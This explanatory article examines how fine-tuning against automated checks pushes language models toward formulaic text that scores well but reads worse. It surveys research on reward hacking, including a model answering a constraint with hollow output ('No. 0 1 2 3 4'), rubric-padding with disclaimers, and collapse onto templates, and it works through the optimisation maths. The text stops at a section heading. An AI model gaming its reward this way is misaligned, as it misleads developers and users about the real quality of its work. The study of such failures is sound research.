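# Formulaic output in fine-tuned language models that passes automated checks but is judged worse by people

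## What does it mean for text to pass the checks and still read worse?

Formulaic text reuses the same phrases, sentence patterns or overall structure across outputs more than comparable human writing does. A language model can start producing it during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Developers often steer that training with automated checks, which test a text without a person reading it. The model may then pass more of the checks than it did before fine-tuning, while readers prefer what it wrote before.

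An invented example shows how this can happen. A food bank wants a short note telling new volunteers why it sorts donated tins by date, and it sets four checks. The note must run to between 60 and 80 words, contain "date" and "shelf", avoid "crucial" and "delve", and close with a one-sentence summary that begins "In short". One answer reads:

> Put the tins with the nearest date at the front of the shelf and the later ones behind them. People take what they can reach, so the older stock goes out while it is still good. A tin that gets pushed to the back can sit there for a year. If you cannot find a date, hand the tin to the shift leader. In short, oldest at the front.

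Another reads:

> Sorting tins by date is not just a chore; it is a way of caring for the people we serve. When every shelf is clear, organised and up to date, volunteers save time, families get fresh food and nothing goes to waste. Whether you are new or experienced, small habits make a big difference. In short, sorting by date keeps our food bank safe, efficient and welcoming.

Both pass all four checks. The second is grammatical, on topic and gives a reason of sorts, but a volunteer who reads it still does not know where to put a tin. Its sentences would also fit other subjects with a few nouns changed. A library's note, for example, could open with "Sorting returned books is not just a chore; it is a way of caring for the readers we serve." Readers may not mind this in a single note, but they probably will after forty. The four checks do not detect the difference because they test only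 length and wording, one note at a time.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and builds its text by picking among them. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside the model so that some continuations become more probable and others less. Developers fine-tune models in three main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and answers they consider good, then train the model to make similar answers more probable. The model's output resembles those examples, including their faults. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small models partly on casual answers from the discussion site Reddit, and they partly blame those answers for the shallow text that resulted.

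Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that someone preferred and one that they rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of this type, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers instead of learning from written ones, a check scores them, and the update makes the better-scored answers more likely. Much recent work uses a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) credits to the DeepSeekMath paper of Shao and colleagues (2024). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the check scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. It then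 makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The group's average replaces the value function estimate that the older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs, as *RM-R1* (2025) explains. To keep the model from changing too fast, GRPO caps how much any one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability and adds a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference model.

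Suppose four notes for the food bank pass four, three, three and two of the four checks. Their scores are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. The adjusted scores are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training moves the model towards the first note and away from the last. If the two notes quoted above are grouped with two others that fail at least one check, both quoted notes receive the same positive value, and the update favours them equally. If all four notes in a group pass everything, each value is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal fades. The score then can't move the model from the stock version towards the plain one.

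### Four kinds of automated check

The food bank's checks are programmed rules, the simplest kind. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, divide a user's input into a request, which sets the task, and constraints, which set conditions on the answer. For each constraint, a small program returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and in training the reward is the share of constraints met. IFEval, a set of test prompts from 2023, covers length, required keywords and output format, and IFBench (2025) covers a wider range of constraints. Developers like such rules because they take little compute and give the same result every time. But the rules don't test whether the answer fulfils the request, so an answer that ignores it can score as well as one that deals with it fully. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial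 Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, nevertheless rates instruction following on IFBench's constraint scores alone.

A rubric checks more of the content. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual form in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and a language model acting as verifier marks each one as met or not met. Weights are positive for things the answer should have and negative for things it should avoid. The score is the weight of the desired criteria met plus the weight of the undesired ones avoided, divided by the total weight. For the food bank, an invented rubric might give 5 points for stating that older tins go out first, 3 for mentioning waste, and −2 for a false statement about food safety. A strict verifier would give the plain note 7 out of 10, because it implies waste without naming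 it. The stock note would get 5 out of 10, because it names waste but doesn't state which tins go out first.

A rubric can distinguish between two notes that the programmed rules score alike, but it can fail in two ways. The verifier may misapply a criterion, for instance by crediting a point that the text only implies or by accepting half of a two-part requirement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on such errors, concludes that models applying rubrics fail mostly by accepting what they should reject. The rubric itself may also omit something, which a better verifier would not fix. The stock note would score 10 out of 10 if it gained the sentence "Older tins go out first", even though it would still be formulaic.

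Overlap metrics compare an answer with an existing reference text. ROUGE counts shared words and short runs of words, and its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, so it can credit a paraphrase that ROUGE would not. Because both measure resemblance to one particular answer, a good answer that takes a different approach scores low, while one that copies the reference's wording but drops a "not" loses very little. Li and colleagues report that these metrics agree poorly with human preferences on longer texts because they don't capture clarity, relevance and suitability of style.

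Of the automated checks, reward models come closest to a reader's judgment. Developers train a reward model on people's ratings, or on their choices between pairs of answers, until it can score texts that nobody has rated. In principle it can learn any quality that influenced the raters, including tone and clarity, but in practice it learns whatever correlated with their approval in the training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives length as the standard example. Raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may assume a long one is thorough, so the reward model learns to reward length itself. It also outputs only a single number, with no reason for the score. Some developers replace the human raters with a language model, and the scores then reflect whatever that model fails to notice.

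### Reward hacking

Each of these checks is a proxy for quality, which nobody can measure directly. Quality depends on the reader, the occasion and trade-offs such as the one between completeness and brevity, but a score reduces all of this to one number. Wang and colleagues call this compression and point out that different texts can get the same score as a result, as the two food-bank notes do under the programmed rules.

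Reward hacking means raising the score that training optimises while moving away from the quality the score is meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues use the term in this sense, which applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking doesn't require intent. Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that repeatedly preferring high-scoring outputs is enough to make a rare flaw common, provided that the flaw scores well. The same thing can happen without any change to the model's weights, when a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, or keeps revising a standing prompt until the score goes up.

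Sources disagree about how unavoidable this is. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it arises whenever reinforcement learning optimises an imperfect stand-in, and Wang and colleagues call it inevitable. Wahi's counterexample is a score that equals true quality plus a constant. The score is wrong for every text but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Whether a check ranks texts correctly therefore seems a better measure of the danger than imperfection alone. A check becomes dangerous when it misorders texts that the model can produce, or gives the same score to texts that a reader would tell apart.

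Wahi cautions that true quality is an idealisation, which affects all the evidence on this subject. A researcher who reports that quality fell has relied on a second measure, such as expert readers, separate tests or another language model, and the claim is only as reliable as that measure.

### Hollow, bloated and templated text

Training against a check can damage text in several ways, and three of them are easy to confuse.

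Hollow text meets the constraint without answering the request. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, a request and required the response to contain exactly five numbers. It returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the automated check. Without the constraint, the model answered the same request with a substantive explanation. Three language models acting as judges rated the constrained answer far lower, and almost any reader would see the fault too.

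Bloated text answers the question but includes extra material to raise its score. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that this happens with rubrics because rubric writers can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading, tangential or padded. A boilerplate disclaimer can then satisfy a safety criterion, and headings and bullet points can satisfy a style criterion. Reward models that favour length have a similar effect, and Wang and colleagues describe models that pad their answers with repeated statements and empty phrases. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models as judges, but a few people have also objected to bloat. In Li and colleagues' paper, four of the paper's authors rated answers with the model names hidden and marked down the long-winded output of a model trained against a reward model.

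Templated text repeats one pattern across many outputs. The stock food-bank note is an example. It keeps to the length limit and gives a reason, so it is neither bloated nor quite hollow, and a reader can see its fault only by comparing it with the library's note and the thirty-eight others. Only templated text is formulaic in the strict sense, in which a template is a pattern that recurs at least a set number of times in a body of text. Wang and colleagues describe a similar effect in preference training, where a model's probabilities concentrate on a narrow set of "safe" answers of little use. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report that an early project that trained a model against written principles produced boilerplate language when the training went too far. Both works are surveys and report the effect at second hand, so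 they are better evidence that the fault exists than of how large it is.

The faults can occur together. For example, a disclaimer at the end of every answer bloats each one and is also a template. They still need different tests, since a reader can spot a hollow answer by comparing it with its request but has to read many answers to find a template. Fixing one fault may also leave another in place. A word limit reduces bloat but doesn't stop forty notes from opening the same way. All of these faults are encouraged by how the checks score text. A rule that tests only the constraint gives the model no reward for answering the request, a rubric made up mostly of things to include rewards each addition, and a check that scores one text at a time doesn't penalize writing the same text again.

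## How is formulaic text recognised and measured?

Anyone who reads forty food-bank notes in a row will probably notice that they are alike, but measuring the similarity requires deciding what counts as a repeat. Two notes may share exact words, sentence structure or the order in which they make their points. Researchers have built measures for each, and one measure may completely miss a pattern that another detects.

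### Repeated wording and sentence shapes

The simplest method is to count phrases. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes collections of model-written text that match existing collections of human English and Czech. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the English model-written collection and never in the matching human one. It comes mainly from several companies' models that were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and is rare or absent in the output of models without that training.

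Phrase counts miss a pattern whose words change each time. To catch such patterns, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, count sentence shapes. A program labels every word in a collection with its part of speech, such as adjective or plural noun. It then takes every run of four to eight consecutive labels and counts how often each run occurs. A run that recurs at least a set number of times is a syntactic template. Here are four invented sentences:

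> Careful volunteers check every label. Kind librarians greet each visitor. Patient gardeners protect this tree. Skilled bakers respect the oven.

No word occurs twice, but each sentence consists of an adjective, a plural noun, a verb, a determiner (a word such as "every" or "the") and a singular noun. With a threshold of four, that run of five labels and the two runs of four inside it are templates, but with a threshold of five, the sentences contain none. The threshold must therefore suit the size of the collection. For summaries of film reviews, Shaib and colleagues kept the 100 most common runs, the rarest of which appeared four times.

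They report three figures for each collection. The first, the template rate, is the share of texts that contain at least one template. The second is the average number of templates per text divided by the average number of words per text, which adjusts for long texts having more chances to contain a template. For the third, they join the part-of-speech labels of the whole collection and compress them with gzip, which shortens repeated sequences, so the file shrinks more when the grammar is more repetitive.

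In the study, nine models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, summarised film reviews, news articles and medical evidence. The table shows the share of texts that contain at least one six-label template.

| Material | Model summaries (average) | Human summaries | Source texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95% | 46.4% | 29.3% |
| News | 89.6% | 36.0% | 98.4% |
| Medical evidence | 88.3% | 83.3% | 98.5% |

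The paper's best-known comparison, 95% for models against 38% for people, comes from the film reviews, and the human figure averages the human summaries with the source reviews. The gap nearly disappears for reviews of medical evidence, because people also write those to a formula. News articles have a higher rate than the models' summaries of them, probably because the articles are much longer. Per thousand words, the articles contain about 20 templates, human summaries 13 and model summaries between 24 and 42.

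The same correction weakens part of the film-review result. GPT-4o's summaries contain 41 templates per thousand words, just above the 40 in human summaries, while Llama 3's contain 151. Most models still exceed the human rate, but by very different amounts. These results are from 2024. The more recent studies discussed below measure other kinds of repetition, so they can't show whether the 95% figure holds for current models.

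Shaib and colleagues also looked for where the templates came from. They used OLMo, a model whose developers publish its pre-training data, the general collection of text that a model learns from before fine-tuning. From a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data, they listed the 50,000 most common runs of six labels. The list contained 75% of the templates OLMo produced, but only 34% of randomly chosen runs that were not templates. Starting with its first saved version, after 4 billion tokens of training, OLMo assigned higher probability to the templated text than to other text.

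Fine-tuning therefore didn't create most of these sentence patterns, but it may have made them more common. The template rates can't show whether it did, because all nine models had already been fine-tuned. The counts for "a testament to the" suggest that fine-tuning can make a phrase much more common. A model probably learns many patterns in pre-training, and fine-tuning then makes it use some of them more often, which would explain both findings.

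Changing how the model picks its words had little effect on how often templates appeared. Developers can raise a setting called temperature, which makes less probable words more likely to appear. Across all the settings tried, between 95.8% and 97.8% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template.

### The same argument in different words

A run of eight labels is often shorter than a sentence, so it can't show that two notes make the same points in the same order. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats each passage of a text as the answer to an unstated question. The stock food-bank note first answers "Why is this more than a chore?" and then "Who benefits when people do it well?" A library's note could answer the same two questions without sharing a noun. On this measure, two texts are more similar the more they answer each other's questions.

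GPT-4o divides each text into segments, replaces specific people and things with general terms, and writes one or two questions per segment. It then looks for sentences in the other text that answer those questions. The score for two segments is the harmonic mean of the results in both directions, which is high only when both are high.

Namuduri and colleagues applied this to 100 obituaries, stories and blog posts, 90 written by three models and ten by people. The models reused structures more than the people did, even when small changes to the prompt called for different content. Their structures also resembled those of other models more than those of human writers. Ten human texts are too few to estimate how large the difference is.

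QUDsim is also a rough measure. Six linguistics students matched segments by hand, and QUDsim's matches scored 0.38 against theirs on a scale where 1 means finding every correct match and no wrong ones. Counting shared words scored 0.30, and asking GPT-4o-mini directly how similar the segments were scored 0.36. The students found the task hard too. When two of them looked for sentences that answered the same question, their selections overlapped by less than half.

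Other researchers have defined structural templates for a single kind of writing. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, studied replies to people seeking emotional support on Reddit. They listed ten tactics, such as restating the person's situation, reassuring them that their feelings are normal, and giving advice. Human raters marked the tactics in 303 model replies and 290 replies by people with a psychology background.

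One sequence fits 83% to 90% of the replies from each of three models, compared with 40% of the human replies. It opens by alternating restatement with reassurance, sometimes adding an expression of sympathy, then alternates advice or information with more encouragement.

The researchers had chosen the sequence to fit these replies, so they tested it again on newer models and a larger set of posts. This time a language model marked the tactics. The sequence fitted 60% to 83% of model replies and 6% of human replies, which were highly rated Reddit comments. The gap may be wider partly because the human writers were different. About two-thirds of the Reddit comments included a personal experience, a tactic the sequence leaves out.

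A template of this kind can reveal structure that counting words or grammatical patterns would miss, but someone has to define the tactics first, and the list of empathy tactics wouldn't help with food-bank notes.

### Why a check needs more than one text

Repetition across outputs can be found only by comparing them. If a food bank scores each of its forty notes separately, a note gets the same score whether the other thirty-nine are copies of it or all different, and averaging the scores doesn't reveal the repetition either. A programmed rule can forbid a word such as "delve", but only after someone has compared enough texts to notice that models overuse it.

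Some repetition occurs within a single text, where a check can find it. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) measures how sequences of different lengths recur through a text, and finds that the pattern is stable in human writing but shifts with model size in generated text. That kind of measure wouldn't detect a stock opening that appears once in each of forty notes.

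Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, show that a set of texts can lose variety even when each text seems to keep its meaning. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish human texts from before ChatGPT's release, including Reddit stories and computer science abstracts. On an automatic measure of how close each rewrite was in meaning to its original, 87% of the scores were above 0.95, where 1 means identical. But the variance in writing complexity across texts fell by between 21% and 50%, depending on the model and the source of the texts. An editor who compared each rewrite with its original could have approved nearly all of them without noticing that loss.

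According to *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), evaluations of language models often compare one generated text with one human text, which misses this kind of change. The alternative is to compare a set of outputs with a set of human texts.

One common measure for this is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A separate model first turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. A formula then gives every pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1. The squared MMD is

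average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts.

The measure is zero when the two sets have the same distribution, and it grows as their distributions differ more. Suppose pairs of human-written food-bank notes have an average similarity of 0.2, pairs of model-written notes 0.8, and mixed pairs 0.3. The result is 0.2 + 0.8 − (2 × 0.3) = 0.4. If the model's notes were as varied as the human ones and covered the same ground, all three averages would be 0.2 and the result would be zero. A result of 0.4 doesn't require any single note to be odd or faulty, because the 0.8 comes from how closely the model's notes resemble one another.

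Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, used MMD on Qwen3 models after supervised fine-tuning on 185,000 web texts. Even with the best settings, these models didn't match the distribution of the human texts they had learned to imitate. Rosmine is an independent developer promoting a proprietary training method meant to bring outputs closer to human text, so the figures need outside confirmation.

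The same post also reports a simpler measure, the share of texts in which three sentences in a row begin with the same word. This happens in 17.4% of the human texts, often because the text contains a list, and in 53.3% of the fine-tuned model's texts at a temperature of 0.7. The feature is common enough in human writing that a single text with it is no cause for concern, and only the rate across many texts distinguishes the model's output.

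Set-level measures also have gaps. MMD based on embeddings mainly reflects content, and its single score doesn't show which pattern produced it. Another measure that Rosmine used compares how often each word or piece of a word occurs in the two sets. For one fine-tuned model, ten very common items, including "the" and the full stop, accounted for 87% of the squared distance, so a rare stock phrase would hardly affect it. Fine-tuned models of three sizes scored 0.996 or 0.997 on MAUVE, which has a maximum of 1, and those scores are too close to tell the models apart.

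All of these comparisons also depend on which human texts are used, since a model whose output matched a set of shallow human answers would score well.

### What copy-editors mark as slop

Counts can't decide which patterns bother a reader. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, began with people's complaints instead. "Slop" is an informal name for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from AI. The researchers asked 19 people who worked in fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it and list its features. They sorted the answers into seven codes:

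- **Density:** many words with little information.
- **Relevance:** material that doesn't serve the question or purpose.
- **Factuality:** false or misleading claims.
- **Bias:** a one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one.
- **Structure:** repetition and templates.
- **Coherence:** poor organisation or an argument that is hard to follow.
- **Tone:** an unsuitable voice, including unnatural phrasing, wordiness and needless jargon.

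Nine of the experts mentioned relevance and seven mentioned repetition, but only two mentioned templates.

Five professional copy-editors then tried the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries, and met to agree on how to apply them. In the main study, three of the five each read 71 articles and 41 answers, including 45 articles and ten answers that all three read. Some of the articles were written by people. For each text, the editor first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned codes to them.

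Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be judged slop. Across the whole collection, each of the seven codes made that verdict more likely, and relevance had the strongest effect. In news, relevance, density, bias, coherence and tone predicted the verdict, while in the short answers factuality and structure did.

Structure, the code that covers templates, was not a significant predictor in news, the longer of the two kinds of text. This may be because the editors judged one article at a time. They could mark a pattern that recurred within an article or seemed familiar from elsewhere, but nobody asked them to compare articles.

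The editors agreed fairly well on which passages were faulty, with 64% to 80% of the highlighting overlapping, depending on the pair. Their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was close to chance, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between −0.12 and 0.11. One editor highlighted about ten passages per text and another about three. Several codes for problems with information predicted one editor's verdicts, only the code for density predicted another's, and no code reliably predicted the third's. The codes therefore seem more useful for describing what is wrong with a text than for deciding whether it is slop.

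Automatic methods didn't reproduce the editors' verdicts well. Shaib and colleagues gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, which labelled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. The models agreed with the editors at a rate near chance, but the editors agreed with each other no better, so the models' low rate of slop labels is clearer evidence that they were too lenient. A statistical model using only grammatical features did somewhat better than chance. Given one slop text and one other text, it would rank them correctly about 68% of the time.

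### What a low count leaves open

A text can avoid every template and still be false, irrelevant or incoherent, so measuring only repetition can mislead developers. In Rosmine's figures, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 cut the share of texts with three matching sentence openings from 53.3% to 16.3%, slightly below the human rate. However, 36% of the texts generated at 1.0 contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of the human texts, and the sample output jumped between unrelated subjects.

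A high count also doesn't show that readers will object. In the first part of the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, most of the model replies followed the same sequence, yet a separate group of human raters gave the model replies average empathy scores between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies.

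## Why would training against a check produce a template?

A check can favour a template without containing any rule about it. If texts that follow the template pass somewhat more often than other texts, training against the check makes the template more common.

### The optimum of reward training

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, as in GRPO, for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. The penalty helps to keep the text coherent. For each prompt, training then tries to maximise

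average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is the average, over texts that the new model writes, of the logarithm of each text's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The developer chooses β (beta), the penalty per unit of drift.

The best possible solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

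The old probability is the probability the reference model gives to a text, and the reward is the text's score. The term exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one text to another can't improve the total, so reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) must have the same value for every text. Rearranging this condition gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

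The exponential makes the result very sensitive to small differences in reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two texts that are equally probable under the reference model but have rewards that differ by 0.1. If β is 0.001, a common setting, the text with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

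### A safe pattern that scores higher

Suppose the food bank now has twenty checks, and the reward is the share of them that a note passes. The starting model writes 40% of its notes in one safe pattern, like that of the stock note. Notes in this pattern pass 95% of the checks, while notes in its other styles pass 60%. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the example treats a style as one choice with one reward, although real notes in the same style would get different scores.

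With β = 0.1, the products are:

- **Safe pattern:** 0.4 × exp(0.95 / 0.1) ≈ 5,344
- **Other styles:** 0.6 × exp(0.60 / 0.1) ≈ 242

The safe pattern's share is 5,344 / (5,344 + 242), or about 96%. The average reward rises by 0.19, from 0.74 to 0.93, and the drift penalty offsets only 0.07 of that gain.

A weaker penalty lets much smaller differences matter. If the other styles met 90% of the checks instead of 60%, the safe pattern would reach only 52% with β = 0.1, but 99% with β = 0.01.

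The reward scores each note separately, so it doesn't penalise notes for being alike. The drift penalty doesn't either, because it measures only distance from the reference model and so limits shifts towards variety as much as shifts away from it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outputs to the goal of maximising average reward. The drift penalty opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

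Changing the type of penalty gives only limited help. The penalty can also average drift over the reference model's texts instead of the new model's, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in practice do something close to this. Their formula for this version would give the safe pattern a probability of about 85%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which treats whole problem-solving strategies as single choices, proves that the best-scoring strategy can still take almost all the probability under this penalty if its lead is large enough relative to β.

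### Keeping only the texts that pass

A developer can get a similar effect without reinforcement learning by sampling many texts, discarding those that fail the check and fine-tuning the model on the rest. Suppose each note now passes or fails as a whole, and 95% of notes in the safe pattern pass, compared with 60% of the others.

Out of 1,000 notes, 400 use the safe pattern, and 380 of those pass. Of the other 600, 360 pass. The safe pattern therefore appears in 380 of the 740 notes that remain, or about 51%. If the fine-tuned model reproduces that mix and the developer repeats the procedure, the share rises to about 63% after two rounds and 87% after five.

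The later figures apply only if each style's pass rate stays the same. If the model also learned to avoid writing notes that fail within each style, the pass rates would converge and the safe pattern would stop becoming more common.

The same point limits the 96% in the first example. Suppose reward training gives passing notes 1 and failing notes 0, and the model can learn exactly which notes pass. With β = 0.1, the formula removes nearly all failing notes and leaves the passing ones in their old proportions, so the safe pattern ends at 51%, as it does after one round of filtering. It reaches 96% only if safe notes keep a higher reward than the best notes in other styles, or if the model can choose a style but can't control which notes in that style pass.

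### When every style passes equally often

If all styles earned the same reward, the exponential term would cancel and the safe pattern would stay at 40%. A check that rewards all styles equally can't produce a template at this optimum, or remove one. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that equal rewards never make a rare answer more common relative to a frequent one, however low β is.

Real training can miss the optimum, however. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave the same reward for either answer. They repeated standard training across a range of β values, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which the starting model already favoured. By the formula, the original balance between the answers should survive, so something in the training process must have removed it.

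*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one explanation. A real model may be unable to represent the ideal mix of passing outputs, but it can easily concentrate on one of them. When β is small, a slight gain in pass rate outweighs the loss of variety, so training favors the narrow solution. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction. Experimental evidence supports the collapse to a narrow solution itself, but the test involved choosing a digit, which is much simpler than writing a note.

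### Which stage of training loses variety?

Several other causes could produce a template, with or without the check. The evidence is most direct for narrow training examples. Researchers have measured a preference for typical text in human ratings, but they have mostly calculated its effect on a trained model rather than measuring it. Many of the patterns come from pre-training, as the OLMo counts showed, and any imbalance among them persists because the formula multiplies the old probabilities. But pre-training alone can't explain why a model becomes less varied afterwards.

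Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3 to find where that happens, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Olmo 3 is a later model in the OLMo family, and its developers released saved versions from each stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and maths problems. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt, calculated from embeddings.

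The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the base model, which had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned.

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, which is trained to reason before answering, nearly all the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by two models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after that stage and was then trained on examples from more sources. It recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety before DPO reduced variety again. This is good evidence that the breadth of the examples matters, although the two lines also differed in other ways, including whether the examples contained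 reasoning.

The RL-Zero models, which received rewards without any earlier fine-tuning, kept nearly all their variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got between 49% and 61% right on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Reward training may not have changed them much, so their variety may not count against the check as a cause. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same problems. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that loss to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct method, as the formula would predict.

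Some loss of variety is desirable because it comes from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, the prompts with programmed constraints, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

A model's stories can become more formulaic while their vocabulary becomes more varied. On the Think line, the measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the Think and Instruct models to the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons, but it judged one pair at a time, so it could not penalise a plot that recurred across outputs.

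Other work places the main loss of variety at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The Instruct line partly fits that account but the Think line doesn't, so the training data, as well as the method, probably affects which stage reduces variety most.

### Does learning from examples always narrow a model?

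Supervised fine-tuning could narrow a model's output either because the examples are narrow, as in the Think line, or because the model fails to learn the full range of varied examples.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that outputs became less varied after supervised fine-tuning across several models and tests. They propose that this happens because training neglects patterns that are rare in the examples and because the model loses some of what it learned earlier.

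The narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people using the collision ratio, which is the chance that two model answers to the same prompt match divided by the chance that two human answers do. A ratio of 2 means the model effectively has half as many choices as people.

Before fine-tuning on answers to three large social surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four had ratios close to 1. In a second experiment, which used human solutions to programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less, and fine-tuning moved the median ratios of both groups towards the human level. These models had already been tuned to follow instructions, so supervised fine-tuning on varied examples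 can undo some earlier narrowing.

Survey answers are much shorter than essays, and the paper's mathematical guarantee weakens with length. Under the guarantee, the difference between the two chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model. That divergence adds up over the tokens of a text. At an average of 0.02 per token, a 90-token note has a divergence of 1.8, and the square root of that is about 1.3. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so the guarantee adds no information about a note of that length.

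Length may help explain why Rosmine's models still repeated sentence openings far more often than the human web texts they had trained on. Some of the repetition may also have survived from earlier tuning. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* reports that Rosmine started from versions of Qwen3 already tuned to follow instructions, because the base versions followed them poorly. The mismatch has experimental support, but the comparison can't show whether supervised fine-tuning created it or failed to remove it.

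### Raters who favour typical text

Preference training can favour a template even when it is no better than the alternatives. People tend to like familiar text and find it more believable because it is easier to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this tendency affects the ratings used to train reward models. They describe the reward as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(old probability) + noise

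The old probability comes from a base model and stands for how typical the text is. If α (alpha) is above zero, a typical text gets a bonus on top of its usefulness. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

The exponent is greater than 1, so text that was already common becomes more common even when every option is equally useful. Suppose three equally useful styles start with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the first style's share rises to 47%. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5 and the share rises to 68%. The bonus acts as a tie-breaker, so it matters most for stories, jokes and other tasks with many good answers.

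To test whether raters give such a bonus, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. Answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

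The association is clear, but part of α could reflect real quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the clearer one. The estimates also use probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so the estimates can't be inserted directly to predict how far a model's output will narrow. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on ratings with and without the typicality bonus.

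This cause applies only when training uses raters or a model trained to imitate them. It can't explain a template that arises from training against programmed rules alone, unless the starting model had already learned it in preference training.

### Similar text from different models

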